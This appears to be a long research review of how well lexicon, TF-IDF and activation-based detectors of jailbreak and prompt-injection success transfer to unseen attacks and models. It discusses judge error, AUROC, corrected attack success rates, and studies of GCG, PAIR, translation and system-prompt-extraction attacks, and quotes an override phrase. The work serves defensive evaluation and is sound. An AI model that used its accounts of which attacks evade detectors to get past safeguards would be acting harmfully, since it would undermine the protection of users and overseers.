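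A comparison on 300 matched cases is firmer evidence. One pressuring prompt increased unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, a difference of 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). However, the reference labels came from another language model, so the experiment shows that two automatic judges can disagree about an effect, but not which one people would agree with.

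The measured score also depends on which answers are checked. The same scorer had an F1 of only 0.669 on 550 answers that Crayton had picked to include many difficult cases. A sample like that is good for finding errors, but a researcher can't use it to estimate how common errors are without knowing how it was drawn and reweighting it.

#### An example of the check

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, a study of attacks on models that read images. The attacks put a written request in an image, either alone or with different surroundings. A person labelled 250 answers, with extra answers drawn from near the judge's threshold, where a small change in score would flip the verdict. The researchers then reweighted the results to estimate how human labels would change each attack success rate.

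| Image | Answers labelled | Agreement | Kappa | Change in ASR with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 69 | 84.1% | 0.68 | +7.2 points |
| Request with padding | 64 | 79.7% | 0.59 | +1.6 points |
| Request with unrelated photographs | 59 | 79.7% | 0.58 | −3.4 points |
| Request with related scenes | 58 | 75.9% | 0.50 | +3.4 points |

Kappa measures agreement adjusted for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The changes in the first and third rows differ by 10.6 points. Adding unrelated photographs raised the ASR by 34 points on Gemma 3 4B, the model that reacted most strongly, so that result still holds. The paper relies on certain orderings of the four conditions, and none of them reversed.

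Chen and colleagues conclude that judge error changes none of their findings, but their check doesn't fully support that conclusion. Their main finding, a 12-point difference on another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, comes from conditions with no human labels. Switching to a second automatic judge also changed one attack success rate by as much as 18 points. Still, checking the judge separately under each condition is the right approach, and few studies do it.

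For a lexicon, the equivalent is to take a random sample of answers from every cell and have people label them without seeing the attack, the model or the judge's verdict. Small differences in the judge's errors take more labels to detect than large ones. By Crayton's estimate, detecting a difference between false positive rates of about 20% and 30% takes 292 failures per condition. In the previous section's example of 2,000 answers, an ASR of 25% would leave 300 failures per attack method, so people would have to label nearly all of those failures. At that size, it is simpler to label the whole dataset by hand.

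### The transfer matrix

Once the labels are sound, the researcher can arrange the scores in a matrix with a row for each training slice and a column for each test slice. The AUROCs in this example are invented, and each lexicon is tested on requests outside its training data.

| Trained on | Role-play | Appeal to authority | Multi-turn | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | **0.95** | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
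| Appeal to authority | 0.84 | **0.93** | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Multi-turn | 0.85 | 0.87 | **0.92** | 0.54 |
| Translation | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 | **0.90** |
| All attacks except the tested one | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| All attacks (random split) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Transfer gap | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The transfer gap is the score on the random split minus the score when the tested attack is held out. The random-split row has a separate score for each attack, because a pooled AUROC would also reward the detector for recognising the attack, making the gap too large.

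The bold diagonal is the ceiling from the previous section. Translation's 0.90 on the diagonal means that its answers contain words that separate success from failure, but a detector trained on the other attacks doesn't learn them. The matrix need not be symmetric. Training on role-play and testing on appeals to authority gives 0.80, while the reverse gives 0.84.

The average held-out score, with each attack counted equally, is 0.81 and the worst is 0.56. Both belong in the results. The average hides the fact that the lexicon is nearly useless on translated attacks, while the worst score alone would hide that it works on the other three. The same layout works for target models, with a row and a column for each model. (The retention of individual weights can help to explain a gap, but it doesn't measure one.)

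### Why AUROC is not enough

The full definition of AUROC allows for tied scores. If *S*<sub>+</sub> is the score of a random success and *S*<sub>−</sub> the score of a random failure, then

$$\text{AUROC}=P(S_+>S_-)+\tfrac12P(S_+=S_-)$$

The second term matters for lexicons because all answers that contain none of the listed phrases get the same score. For a detector that outputs only yes or no, the formula reduces to the average of sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate). The refusal list in JailbreakBench had a sensitivity of 0.909 and a specificity of 0.358, so its AUROC was 0.63.

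AUROC's weakness is that it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of failed attacks in training are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of successful attacks have the same distribution but with mean 2.5. The researcher sets the threshold at 1.64, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. A new attack might produce shorter answers that match fewer phrases that signal success, lowering every score by 1.5. Longer answers could raise the scores instead.

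| Scores under the new attack | AUROC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.96 | 80% | 5% |
| All lower by 1.5 | 0.96 | 26% | 0.1% |
| All higher by 1.5 | 0.96 | 99% | 44% |

The AUROC is the same in every row, although the second detector misses most successes and the third wrongly flags nearly half of the failures. The main results should therefore include the true and false positive rates on each held-out slice, at a threshold fixed in training. Both rates are needed because the third detector's true positive rate looks excellent on its own.

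Tehabsim and colleagues tested prompt-side detectors that mostly read a model's activations. They first set thresholds on 200 curated harmless instructions, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. On harmless prompts from real users, the false positive rate of one detector, MTK, was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. They then set thresholds on real users' prompts, aiming for 1%. At that setting, MTK caught an average of only 17.4% of the attacks on Llama 3 across the 12 attack sets, although its AUROC averaged 0.962.

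After a bad result, the researcher can choose a second threshold using the held-out slice's labels. Nobody has those labels when a new attack appears, so the new result is only a diagnosis and belongs in a separate column. In both shifted rows of the table, a new threshold restores the first row's 80% and 5%, so the phrases still work and only the threshold needs replacing. If no threshold helps, the ranking has failed.

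Tehabsim and colleagues found both kinds of failure on the suffix attack from the previous section. MTK ranked the attacks on Llama 3 well, so its misses there came from the threshold. HiddenDetect, another detector that reads activations, had an AUROC of 0.090 on the same model, so it usually scored the attacks below harmless prompts.

### Precision depends on how common the positives are

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are real positives. If a fraction π of all examples are positive, then

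$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

A prompt-side detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless prompts would have 94% precision on a test set that is half attacks. In use, perhaps 2% of prompts are attacks. Out of 10,000 prompts, the same detector would then catch 160 of the 200 attacks and flag 490 of the 9,800 harmless prompts. Its precision would be about 25%, meaning three out of four alarms would be false.

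F1 combines precision with the true positive rate, so it also changes with π, the share of positives. This detector has an F1 of 0.86 on the balanced set and 0.38 in use. In a response-side test, this effect can look like a transfer gap, because a lexicon with identical error rates on two attacks gets a lower F1 on the attack that succeeds less often. Accuracy has a similar problem. True and false positive rates don't depend on π in this way, so they are safer for comparing slices. The researcher can then use them to calculate precision for whatever share of positives users expect.

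### What detector errors do to the attack success rate

Most people use a response-side lexicon to calculate an ASR, so the errors that matter most are those that change this number. If *p* is the true rate, the measured rate is

$$m=\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})(1-p)$$

The first part counts the successes the lexicon detects, and the second counts the failures it wrongly flags. Suppose two attacks both succeed 20% of the time. On the familiar attack, the lexicon has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, so the measured ASR is 0.19 + 0.04 = 23%. On the new one, it still detects 95% of successes but misses most of the refusals, so its specificity is 0.40. The measured ASR is then 0.19 + 0.48 = 67%, almost three times as high, even though the two attacks are equally effective.

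A specificity of 0.40 is plausible, since the refusal list had a specificity of 0.36 on the mixed JailbreakBench set. People found 110 successes in that set, or 37%, while the list's error rates imply that it classified 74% of the set as successes.

If the error rates are known, solving the equation for *p* recovers the true rate. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after two researchers who published it in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated judges:

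$$\hat p=\frac{m+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

For the familiar attack, this gives 0.18 / 0.90 = 20%, and for the new one 0.07 / 0.35 = 20%.

Gao recommends reporting an ASR corrected for the judge's precision. Multiplying the measured rate by precision removes the false positives but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed, so the result also has to be divided by the judge's sensitivity. Gao's weakest judge caught 6% of the harmful answers, so without that division its corrected ASR would be about 6% of the true rate.

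#### Where the correction breaks down

The error rates have to come from the slice being corrected. Correcting the new attack's 67% with the familiar attack's error rates gives 0.62 / 0.90 = 69%, which is slightly worse than no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the judge's errors don't change from model to model. A transfer test can't assume this, because it is meant to check whether the errors change.

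The MLCommons figures show how the correction can fail when the error rates come from a different set of answers. The judge flagged 18.65% of the answers to attacks. With a false positive rate of 37.9%, it should have flagged at least 37.9% even if none were harmful. Putting the published error rates into the formula gives an ASR of −42%, which is impossible, so those rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. They came from answers to 15 requests by 12 models, whereas the benchmark used 264 requests and eight models. Maple and colleagues don't apply the correction. They warn against reading the absolute rates as precise and use them mainly to grade models against each other, which works only to the extent that the judge makes similar errors on each model.

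Too few labels make the corrected rate imprecise, especially for the new attack. Suppose the researcher estimates specificity from 50 hand-labelled failures. For the familiar attack, the uncertainty in that estimate alone gives the corrected 20% a margin of about 5 points either way. For the new attack, the margin is about 31 points, so the interval extends below zero. The margin is wider because the formula divides by 0.35 instead of 0.90 and because a specificity near one half is harder to estimate precisely.

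This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations for products that don't exist. On one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result. Crayton also tried the correction, with error rates estimated from 48 answers per condition. It reduced a difference of 11.3 points to 3.2 (interval −14.6 to 19.7). Labelling the matched cases directly gave a difference of 7.0 points (interval 2.1 to 11.8).

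At low success rates, uncertainty about specificity matters much more than uncertainty about sensitivity, so most of the hand-labelling should go to failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to divide the labels between successes and failures to get the shortest confidence interval.

Another estimator avoids the division. The researcher labels a random sample from the slice by hand and calculates

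$$\hat p=\bar y_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,(m_{\text{slice}}-m_{\text{sample}})$$

where *ȳ* is the success rate that people found in the sample and the two *m* terms are the rates that the lexicon reports for the whole slice and for the sample. If people find 22%, the lexicon reports 70% for the same answers and 67% for the whole slice, and λ is 1, the estimate is 22 + (67 − 70) = 19%. The method chooses λ to reduce the variance, and the less informative the lexicon is, the closer λ gets to zero, where the estimate is just the human rate. For a lexicon on an unfamiliar attack, this is usually the safer choice, since it needs no assumption about errors on other slices.

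### How certain the results are

If a small cell has four successes and the lexicon catches three of them, its true positive rate is 75%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.95. With *k* hits out of *n*, *q* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

$$\frac{q+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 75 hits out of 100, it narrows to between 0.66 and 0.82.

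Small cells also make the worst score misleading. Suppose a lexicon truly catches 80% of the successes in every one of 20 cells, and each cell has ten successes. In 92% of such experiments, at least one cell will show 60% or less by chance. It is better to combine the cells for each attack or each model and look for the worst of those than to look for the worst single cell.

The Wilson interval assumes that the answers are independent, which is rarely true here. If a request is easy to classify under one attack, it is probably easy under the others too, so four models' answers to 100 requests contain less information than 400 answers to different requests. The usual solution is to resample whole requests:

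```
Repeat 10,000 times:
    Draw 100 of the 100 requests at random, with replacement
    Take all the answers to each drawn request, from every attack and model
        (a request drawn twice counts twice)
    Recalculate the score on each slice, the gaps and the average
Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results
```

Each round uses the same requests for the familiar and held-out slices, so differences in difficulty between requests partly cancel when the gap is calculated. For a corrected ASR, each round also needs new values for sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, did this by resampling whole papers and drawing both error rates from binomial distributions based on the number of labels behind each rate.

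Resampling doesn't give a useful interval for very small slices. If a lexicon catches all four successes in a cell, every resampled score is 100% and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval for the same result is 51% to 100%.

This procedure also keeps the lexicon fixed, so it leaves out the variation from learning the phrases on other data. Relearning the lexicon in every round would include that variation, as long as all copies of a request stay on the same side of the split.

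Even then, the interval covers only new requests under the same attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their own intervals don't cover unseen kinds of attack either. For a claim about new attacks, the sample size is the number of attacks tested. In the matrix above, the four gaps average 0.105, and a rough 95% interval based on their spread runs from −0.10 to 0.31. Collecting more answers to the same four attacks would hardly narrow it.

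## How well does a lexicon work on attack methods it has not seen?

Only two studies appear to have trained a TF-IDF detector on some kinds of attack and tested it on others. Both detectors classify prompts. One reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the new attacks. The other reached about 0.38, which is worse than chance, though much of the difference probably comes from the design of the two tests. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a lexicon applied to responses. The closest evidence is that the hand-written refusal list's agreement with another judge depends heavily on the attack.

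### Two direct tests on prompts

*MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) studied indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. The researchers inserted attack texts at the start, middle or end of emails, tables, articles and code, in English and in machine-translated Bangla. Documents with nothing inserted served as the harmless examples. The attacks came in 15 categories for ordinary text and 10 for code, and no category appeared in both the training and the test data.

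The TF-IDF detectors used sequences of one to three characters, which avoids splitting Bangla into words. This makes them much like a lexicon, but nobody could read their features as a list of phrases.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.83 | 60% | 10% |
| TF-IDF with a support vector machine | 0.84 | 65% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.91 | 98% | 53% |
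| Language model combined with TF-IDF | 0.93 | 89% | 11% |

The false positive rates in the last column are calculated here from the paper's other figures. Another detector flagged every text and had a precision of 71.4%, so 71.4% of the test texts must have been attacks. That is 2.5 attacks for each harmless text, although the paper gives the ratio as about ten to one. Each detector's precision and recall, together with this share of attacks, determine its false positive rate.

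Muhtadi and Tazwar call the lexical signals unexpectedly strong and cite the support vector machine's F1 of 0.77. That is weak evidence, because flagging everything would score 0.83 on the same test. The AUROC of 0.84 is more convincing and is close to that of two multilingual neural models in the comparison. Adding the TF-IDF scores to the fine-tuned language model removed most of its false alarms but made it miss more attacks.

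The study did not test the detector on familiar categories, so the transfer gap is unknown. All the attacks come from the templates of one benchmark, BIPIA, and the harmless documents contain no inserted text. A detector could therefore do well by flagging any text that doesn't belong in an email, regardless of the instructions it contains.

Behring (2026) reports a much worse result in *Prompt-Injection Classification*, a personal research project. Behring trained logistic regression on TF-IDF values for words and character sequences, using four collections of direct injections, in which the user's message tells the model to ignore its instructions. On validation data from the same collections, the detector had an AUROC of 0.992 and caught 93% of attacks. Behring then tested it on a mixture of five other datasets.

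| Test data | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA: injections hidden in documents | 50 | 0 |
| InjecAgent: injections in the output of software tools | 62 | 0 |
| JailbreakBench: harmful and harmless requests | 100 | 100 |
| XSTest: harmful questions and harmless ones that resemble them | 200 | 250 |
| NotInject: harmless prompts that resemble injections | 0 | 339 |

The AUROC on this mixture was about 0.38, so the detector usually scored harmless prompts above the attacks. But 300 of the 412 positives are questions that ask for something harmful without trying to override any instructions, and there is little reason to expect an injection detector to flag them. Almost half of the negatives are harmless prompts written to look like injections. The test therefore both changes the meaning of "attack" and uses unusually difficult harmless examples. Behring gives much the same explanation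 and notes that nobody has yet checked it against the scores of individual prompts.

The threshold transferred badly too. Behring set it to give a 1% false positive rate on the validation data. On the test data, the detector flagged 6.7% of harmless prompts and caught a third of the attacks.

The first test is closer to leave-one-attack-out, because the attack category changed while the task and the type of harmless text stayed the same. It suggests that a fair amount of the lexical signal carries over when the new attacks serve the same purpose as the old ones. The second test shows that the signal can reverse when the new attacks serve a different purpose.

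### Held-out jailbreak types, but only for BERT

Both of those studies trained on injections. The nearest study for jailbreak prompts is *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) combined 1,483 jailbreak prompts with 13,735 ordinary ones and averaged results over 30 random splits.

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy | Jailbreaks caught |
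|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.954 | 88.7% | 84.8% |
| TF-IDF with Extra Trees | 0.986 | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| TF-IDF with LightGBM | 0.987 | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.997 | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Only the first of these is a weighted word list. Extra Trees and LightGBM feed the same TF-IDF values into large sets of decision trees, which can respond to combinations of words. The researchers also enlarged the data by translating prompts into Spanish and back, then swapping in synonyms. If a random split put versions of the same prompt in both the training and test sets, all the scores are somewhat too high.

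They next held out one type of jailbreak at a time, which is the right test, but they tested only BERT because it had done best on the random splits. The table shows the results alongside the number of examples the researchers had labelled by hand and the related types that remained in training.

| Held-out type | Labelled by hand | Related types still in training | Caught by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
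| Character role-play | 112 | Three other kinds of pretending | 96% |
| Superior model | 38 | Sudo mode, simulated jailbreaking | 100% |
| Sudo mode | 22 | Superior model, simulated jailbreaking | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 34 | Superior model, sudo mode | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 10 | None | 92% |

In the middle three types, the prompt claims that the model has special powers or permissions. The paper describes two of them, "superior model" and "simulated jailbreaking", in identical words. When one is held out, the detector still trains on the other, and Hawkins and colleagues say that this helped. Ethical appeal, where the prompt gives a moral reason for breaking the rules, has the lowest score and is the only type with no similar type in the training data.

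The type labels are another weakness. Most of the prompts had no type label, so the researchers trained BERT classifiers on the prompts they had labelled by hand and used them to label the rest. They report an accuracy above 80% for every type. That gives little assurance for ethical appeal, because a classifier that never applied that label would be right far more often. Any ethical appeal the classifier missed would have stayed in the training data, so the detector could have learned from examples of the type that was supposed to be held out.

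The final test groups may also be small. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but if there were 25 ethical appeals, for example, and BERT caught 23, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be 75% to 98%. The drop from BERT's usual 98.3% could then be mostly due to chance.

These results don't show how the TF-IDF detectors would have done. BERT can relate an unfamiliar word to similar words from its training, which a lexicon can't do. However, the attack types in this collection probably share much of their vocabulary. When the researchers extracted typical keywords, "ChatGPT" was common in both jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, but "OpenAI" was typical of jailbreaks, which often discuss the company's policies before asking the model to ignore them. A lexicon containing "OpenAI" might do well on any of the five held-out types but miss the same tricks aimed at another company's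 model. Running the logistic regression through the same five tests would have taken very little work and answered the question for this dataset.

### Harmless prompts that share the attack's words

Holding out an attack tests whether a detector misses new positives, but it doesn't test much about how the detector handles new negatives, where *PIDS-Bench* found the largest failures. The benchmark's prompt-side TF-IDF detector applies logistic regression to one- and two-word phrases, so it is a true lexicon. *PIDS-Bench* doesn't hold out any attack type, since all six are in the training data, but it varies other properties of the prompts.

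| Test set | What differs from training | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test split | Nothing (F1 of 0.966) | – | 5.1% |
| Disguised attacks | Altered characters, of kinds also present in training | 96.5% | – |
| Medicine, law, finance and code | Subject and phrasing | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Harmless prompts about security | Harmless prompts use attack vocabulary | – | 40.9% |
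| Reformatted prompts | Format, with harmless prompts about security | – | 79.2% |

The third row averages the four subjects. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks in the vocabulary of each subject, and the lexicon caught from 91.6% (code) to 99.6% (finance) of them. This is good evidence that the lexicon can catch familiar types of attack in new wording, at least when one model writes all the new attacks.

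The harmless prompts about security discuss subjects such as system prompts, vulnerabilities and the behaviour of models. They include 600 written for the benchmark to be difficult and 872 taken from public collections of instructions and conversations. The lexicon wrongly flagged 33.2% of the difficult prompts and 46.2% of those from public collections, so the errors also occur on prompts that weren't written to test it. Mislabelled attacks can't explain these errors, because when two people checked whether 200 sampled prompts were harmless, they disagreed on only one.

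The weights show what happened. Among the words that count most towards an attack are "tool", "internal", "disregard", "system", "guidelines", "directives" and "instructions". These are sensible choices for a list of attack words, and Akinrele and Gowda added hand-picked flags for similar language to their own detector. But anyone who asks about the security of chatbots uses the same words. Terms for overriding instructions occur in 22.7% of the 872 public prompts, and references to systems, tools or context occur in 39.2%. A question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky got an attack probability of 0.72. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking got 0.85. (The very highest weights went to "and", "the" and "you", which probably reflect differences between the source collections more than anything about attacks.)

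The problem is milder in the legal texts. The lexicon flagged 25.2% of them, but no more than 1.2% of the harmless texts in the other three fields. The legal texts come from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, where words like "guidelines" and "disregard" are presumably routine.

For the last row of the table, the researchers wrapped prompts in a data format, buried them in other text or put an official-looking instruction in front. The harmless prompts in that row were made from prompts about security, so their 79.2% false-alarm rate should be compared with the 40.9% for harmless security prompts, not the 5.1% for ordinary prompts. Even by that comparison, the changes seem to have roughly doubled the false alarms.

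Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the detector's false positive rate on the public security prompts can't fall below 24.1% unless its F1 on the ordinary test split drops below 0.95. Two fine-tuned neural detectors had the same problem, flagging 38.3% and 47.0% of the security prompts and around 80% of the reformatted ones. A fixed set of hand-written patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test split but flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts.

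The researchers added 419 harmless security prompts to the training data of the two neural detectors. The share of prompts flagged by the better detector fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 specially written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. The added examples resembled the specially written prompts, so the detector seems to have learned that style and little about harmless security questions in general. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with the lexicon.

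### Why one held-out test was nearly perfect

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports an apparent counterexample. In its leave-one-family-out test, the prompt-side detector, AdvGuard, caught almost every attack from each of the four held-out families.

AdvGuard gets this result by classifying the pattern of queries across a whole session. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, so an attacker who keeps rewording the same request builds a large cluster of linked queries. A neural network classifies the cluster by the strength and arrangement of its links and does not use the words. All four families are automated methods that produce many variations on a request for the hidden instructions. Holding one out removes its wording, but the other three still provide many examples of persistent rewording.

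This signal is so strong that a detector hardly needs to learn it. In three tests with ordinary conversations mixed in, a simple statistical filter for unusually large clusters caught every attack without any training on attacks. It wrongly flagged between 0% and 6.7% of the harmless queries, and the neural network mainly reduced those false alarms. Since the filter does nearly as well without having seen any attack family, leaving one family out of the detector's training can do little harm.

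The same attack families appear much harder to detect when each prompt is checked on its own, as it is with a lexicon. PromptGuard, an off-the-shelf neural classifier, served as a baseline.

| Attack family | Caught by PromptGuard |
|---|---|
| Hand-written extraction prompts and paraphrases (Zhang) | 95–97% |
| Automated mutation of prompts (PromptFuzz) | 91–95% |
| Optimised extraction prompts (PLeak) | 57% |
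| Prompts from a trained attack agent (LeakAgent) | 35% |

AdvGuard's first stage, which reads single prompts, caught 69% of attacks on the conversation tests when used alone, and 95% or more on five other collections of attack prompts. The near-perfect result therefore shows that repeated probing looks alike across these families, though their vocabulary may differ.

### The refusal list across eight attacks

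There is less evidence for detectors that read responses. Luo and Gowda learned their detector from the answers of several models and tested it on new models, but not on new attacks. The available evidence on attacks is a comparison of judges in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), but its keyword judge is the hand-written refusal list.

The study ran eight attack methods on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. It measured the attack success rate (ASR) with three judges: the refusal list, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, and a Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. The table averages the results over the three target models.

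| Attack method | Final answers per request | Refusal list | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge | List minus Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% | +93.3 |
| Rewording by a second model (PAIR) | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% | +70.7 |
| Rewording by the target model | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% | +65.3 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% | +28.7 |
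| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% | +39.3 |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% | +26.7 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% | +9.3 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% | −1.3 |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% | +4.7 |

The list overstates some attacks far more than others, so it also ranks them differently from the Qwen3 judge. The difference between the list and the judge runs from −1 to +93 points. Translation into low-resource languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, falls from first in the list's ranking to last in the judge's, while persuasion rises from seventh to first. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.46, but this is a rough figure because there are only eight attacks.

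All three judges ranked the target models in the same order, with Vicuna the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least. This is consistent with Helm and colleagues, who found earlier that their keyword judge ranked 82 models much as a language-model judge did. A keyword list can evidently be good enough for comparing models even when it is useless for comparing attacks.

#### Where the extra successes come from

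The translation attack shows one cause. For each of 50 requests, a scoring model picked the most harmful of Vicuna's answers, and Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 it picked. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. The list counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives no help.

Another cause is the number of answers. For four of the methods, the list counts a request as a success if any one of several answers lacks a refusal phrase. Suppose a failed answer has a probability *f* of containing no listed phrase. With *n* independent answers, all of them failures, the chance that the list reports a success is

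$$1-(1-f)^n$$

At *f* = 0.3 this is 30% for one answer and 83% for five. The three methods with the largest gaps all produced several answers per request. Persuasion also did, but its gap is only 9 points, so the style of the failed answers must also matter.

The number of attempts also affects the true success rate, even with the same judge. On Vicuna, according to the Qwen3 judge, rewording by the target model succeeded on 64% of requests and nested fiction on 32%. When the researchers cut rewording from five separate searches to one, its rate fell to 16%, and when they allowed nested fiction five answers instead of one, its rate rose to 66%. The definition of a held-out attack method should therefore include a fixed number of attempts.

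#### Which judge is right

There are no human labels that settle this question. The 31 translated requests are good evidence that the list is badly wrong about the low-resource languages. A separate experiment also gives some support to the Qwen3 judge. The researchers sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any attack. The list reported at least one success for every request, the trained classifier for 80% and the Qwen3 judge for 50%. One of the researchers reviewed the answers and estimated the figure at about 42%, but used no fixed criteria, and the paper treats this as an informal observation.

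Nobody has measured the Qwen3 judge's accuracy in this setting, and the same model wrote the persuasive prompts and guided the PAIR attack. Persuasion is also the method it rates highest. On Vicuna it counted all 50 persuasion requests as successes, while the list counted 46. Every answer to the other four contained a refusal phrase, so either the list missed some harmful answers that began with an apology or the judge counted successes too readily. The trained classifier makes the results harder to interpret, because it found no successes for nested fiction. Without error rates for each attack, none of the figures in the table can be corrected as the previous section describes.

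#### What this means for a learned lexicon

The refusal list's errors show that failure can look quite different from one attack to the next, but they are not a transfer gap, because nobody trained the list on these attacks. If a lexicon were learned from the other seven methods, the failures in its training data would probably include many refusals and few requests repeated in English. It would therefore not learn to give a repeated request a low score, and the verdict would depend mostly on where the threshold was set. Adding phrases that signal success, such as "step 1", might help because a repeated request is unlikely to contain them, but no one has tested this.

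### Held-out attacks without words

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, ran a proper held-out test of detectors that use a model's activations instead of words. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers of five models. They then trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed. The probes therefore work from the prompt but predict the verdict on the answer.

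The held-out tests used the ten most successful attacks, leaving out one at a time. The table gives the range of average accuracies for three kinds of probe, one linear and two non-linear.

| Target model | Accuracy on known attacks | Average accuracy on held-out attacks | Highest success rate of any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | At least 70% | 47–61% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 55–62% | 40% |
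| Llama 3.2 3B | Over 80% | 55–64% | 14% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 74–79% | Over 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | At least 70% | 41–51% | Over 60% |

The probes lost most of their advantage over guessing on every model except Ministral, which had no safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt. If so, choosing better words wouldn't make a lexicon work well on new attacks, because the attacks share no simple signal even in the model's internal state.

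The accuracies may make the transfer look worse than it is. The probes were trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, but most of the held-out tests contained 300 attempts, apparently every attempt with that method, so successes could be rare. On Llama 3.2, no attack succeeded more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been at least 86% accurate, compared with 55–64% for the probes. The probes must have predicted many successes that didn't happen. A badly placed threshold could cause that even if the probes generally scored successes higher than failures. An AUROC for each held-out attack would show how well they did this, but the paper reports accuracy.

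The probes had still learned something real about compliance. When the researchers used a non-linear probe to shift the models' activations towards predicted success on 100 plain harmful requests, the average rate of compliance rose from 21% to 41%. Shifting them the other way lowered it to 5%. So a feature can influence whether a model complies but still predict poorly whether an unfamiliar attack will work.

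## How well does a lexicon work on target models it has not seen?

The most direct evidence comes from Luo and Gowda, who learned a response-side lexicon from one model's answers and tested it on another's. The AUROC was 0.95 between two closely related models and 0.52 between two unrelated ones, but several of the study's scores could be luck because it has so few successful attacks. Larger studies of hand-written refusal lists suggest that a list can rank dozens of models by attack success rate (ASR) roughly correctly and still give estimates far from each model's actual ASR.

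### Training on one model and testing on another

Luo and Gowda used four small models: distilgpt2, Gemma, and the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. distilgpt2 is a text generator from 2019 with no safety training. The researchers sent each model harmful and harmless requests from JailbreakBench, apparently as written, with no attack method added. The transfer tests used three answers per request. The detector was a logistic regression on TF-IDF values.

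| Learned from | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.95 |
| distilgpt2 | Gemma | 0.82 |
| distilgpt2 | distilgpt2 | 0.70 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.67 |
| Gemma | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma | 0.52 |

Luo and Gowda conclude that the lexicon carries over in part, and best within a model family. That is plausible, since two Qwen models of the same generation probably share much of their training and wording. But the test apparently doesn't withhold any requests, so some of the 0.95 score could come from topic words that occur in both models' successes.

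The Gemma scores depend on only four successes, so each AUROC is the average of four numbers, each the share of failures that one success outscores. If one success moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC would fall by 0.25, most of the difference between 0.82 and 0.52. The four successes were about 2% of Gemma's results, so the test must have had about 200 requests. At that size, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 1 for the higher score and 0.23 to 0.81 for the lower one.

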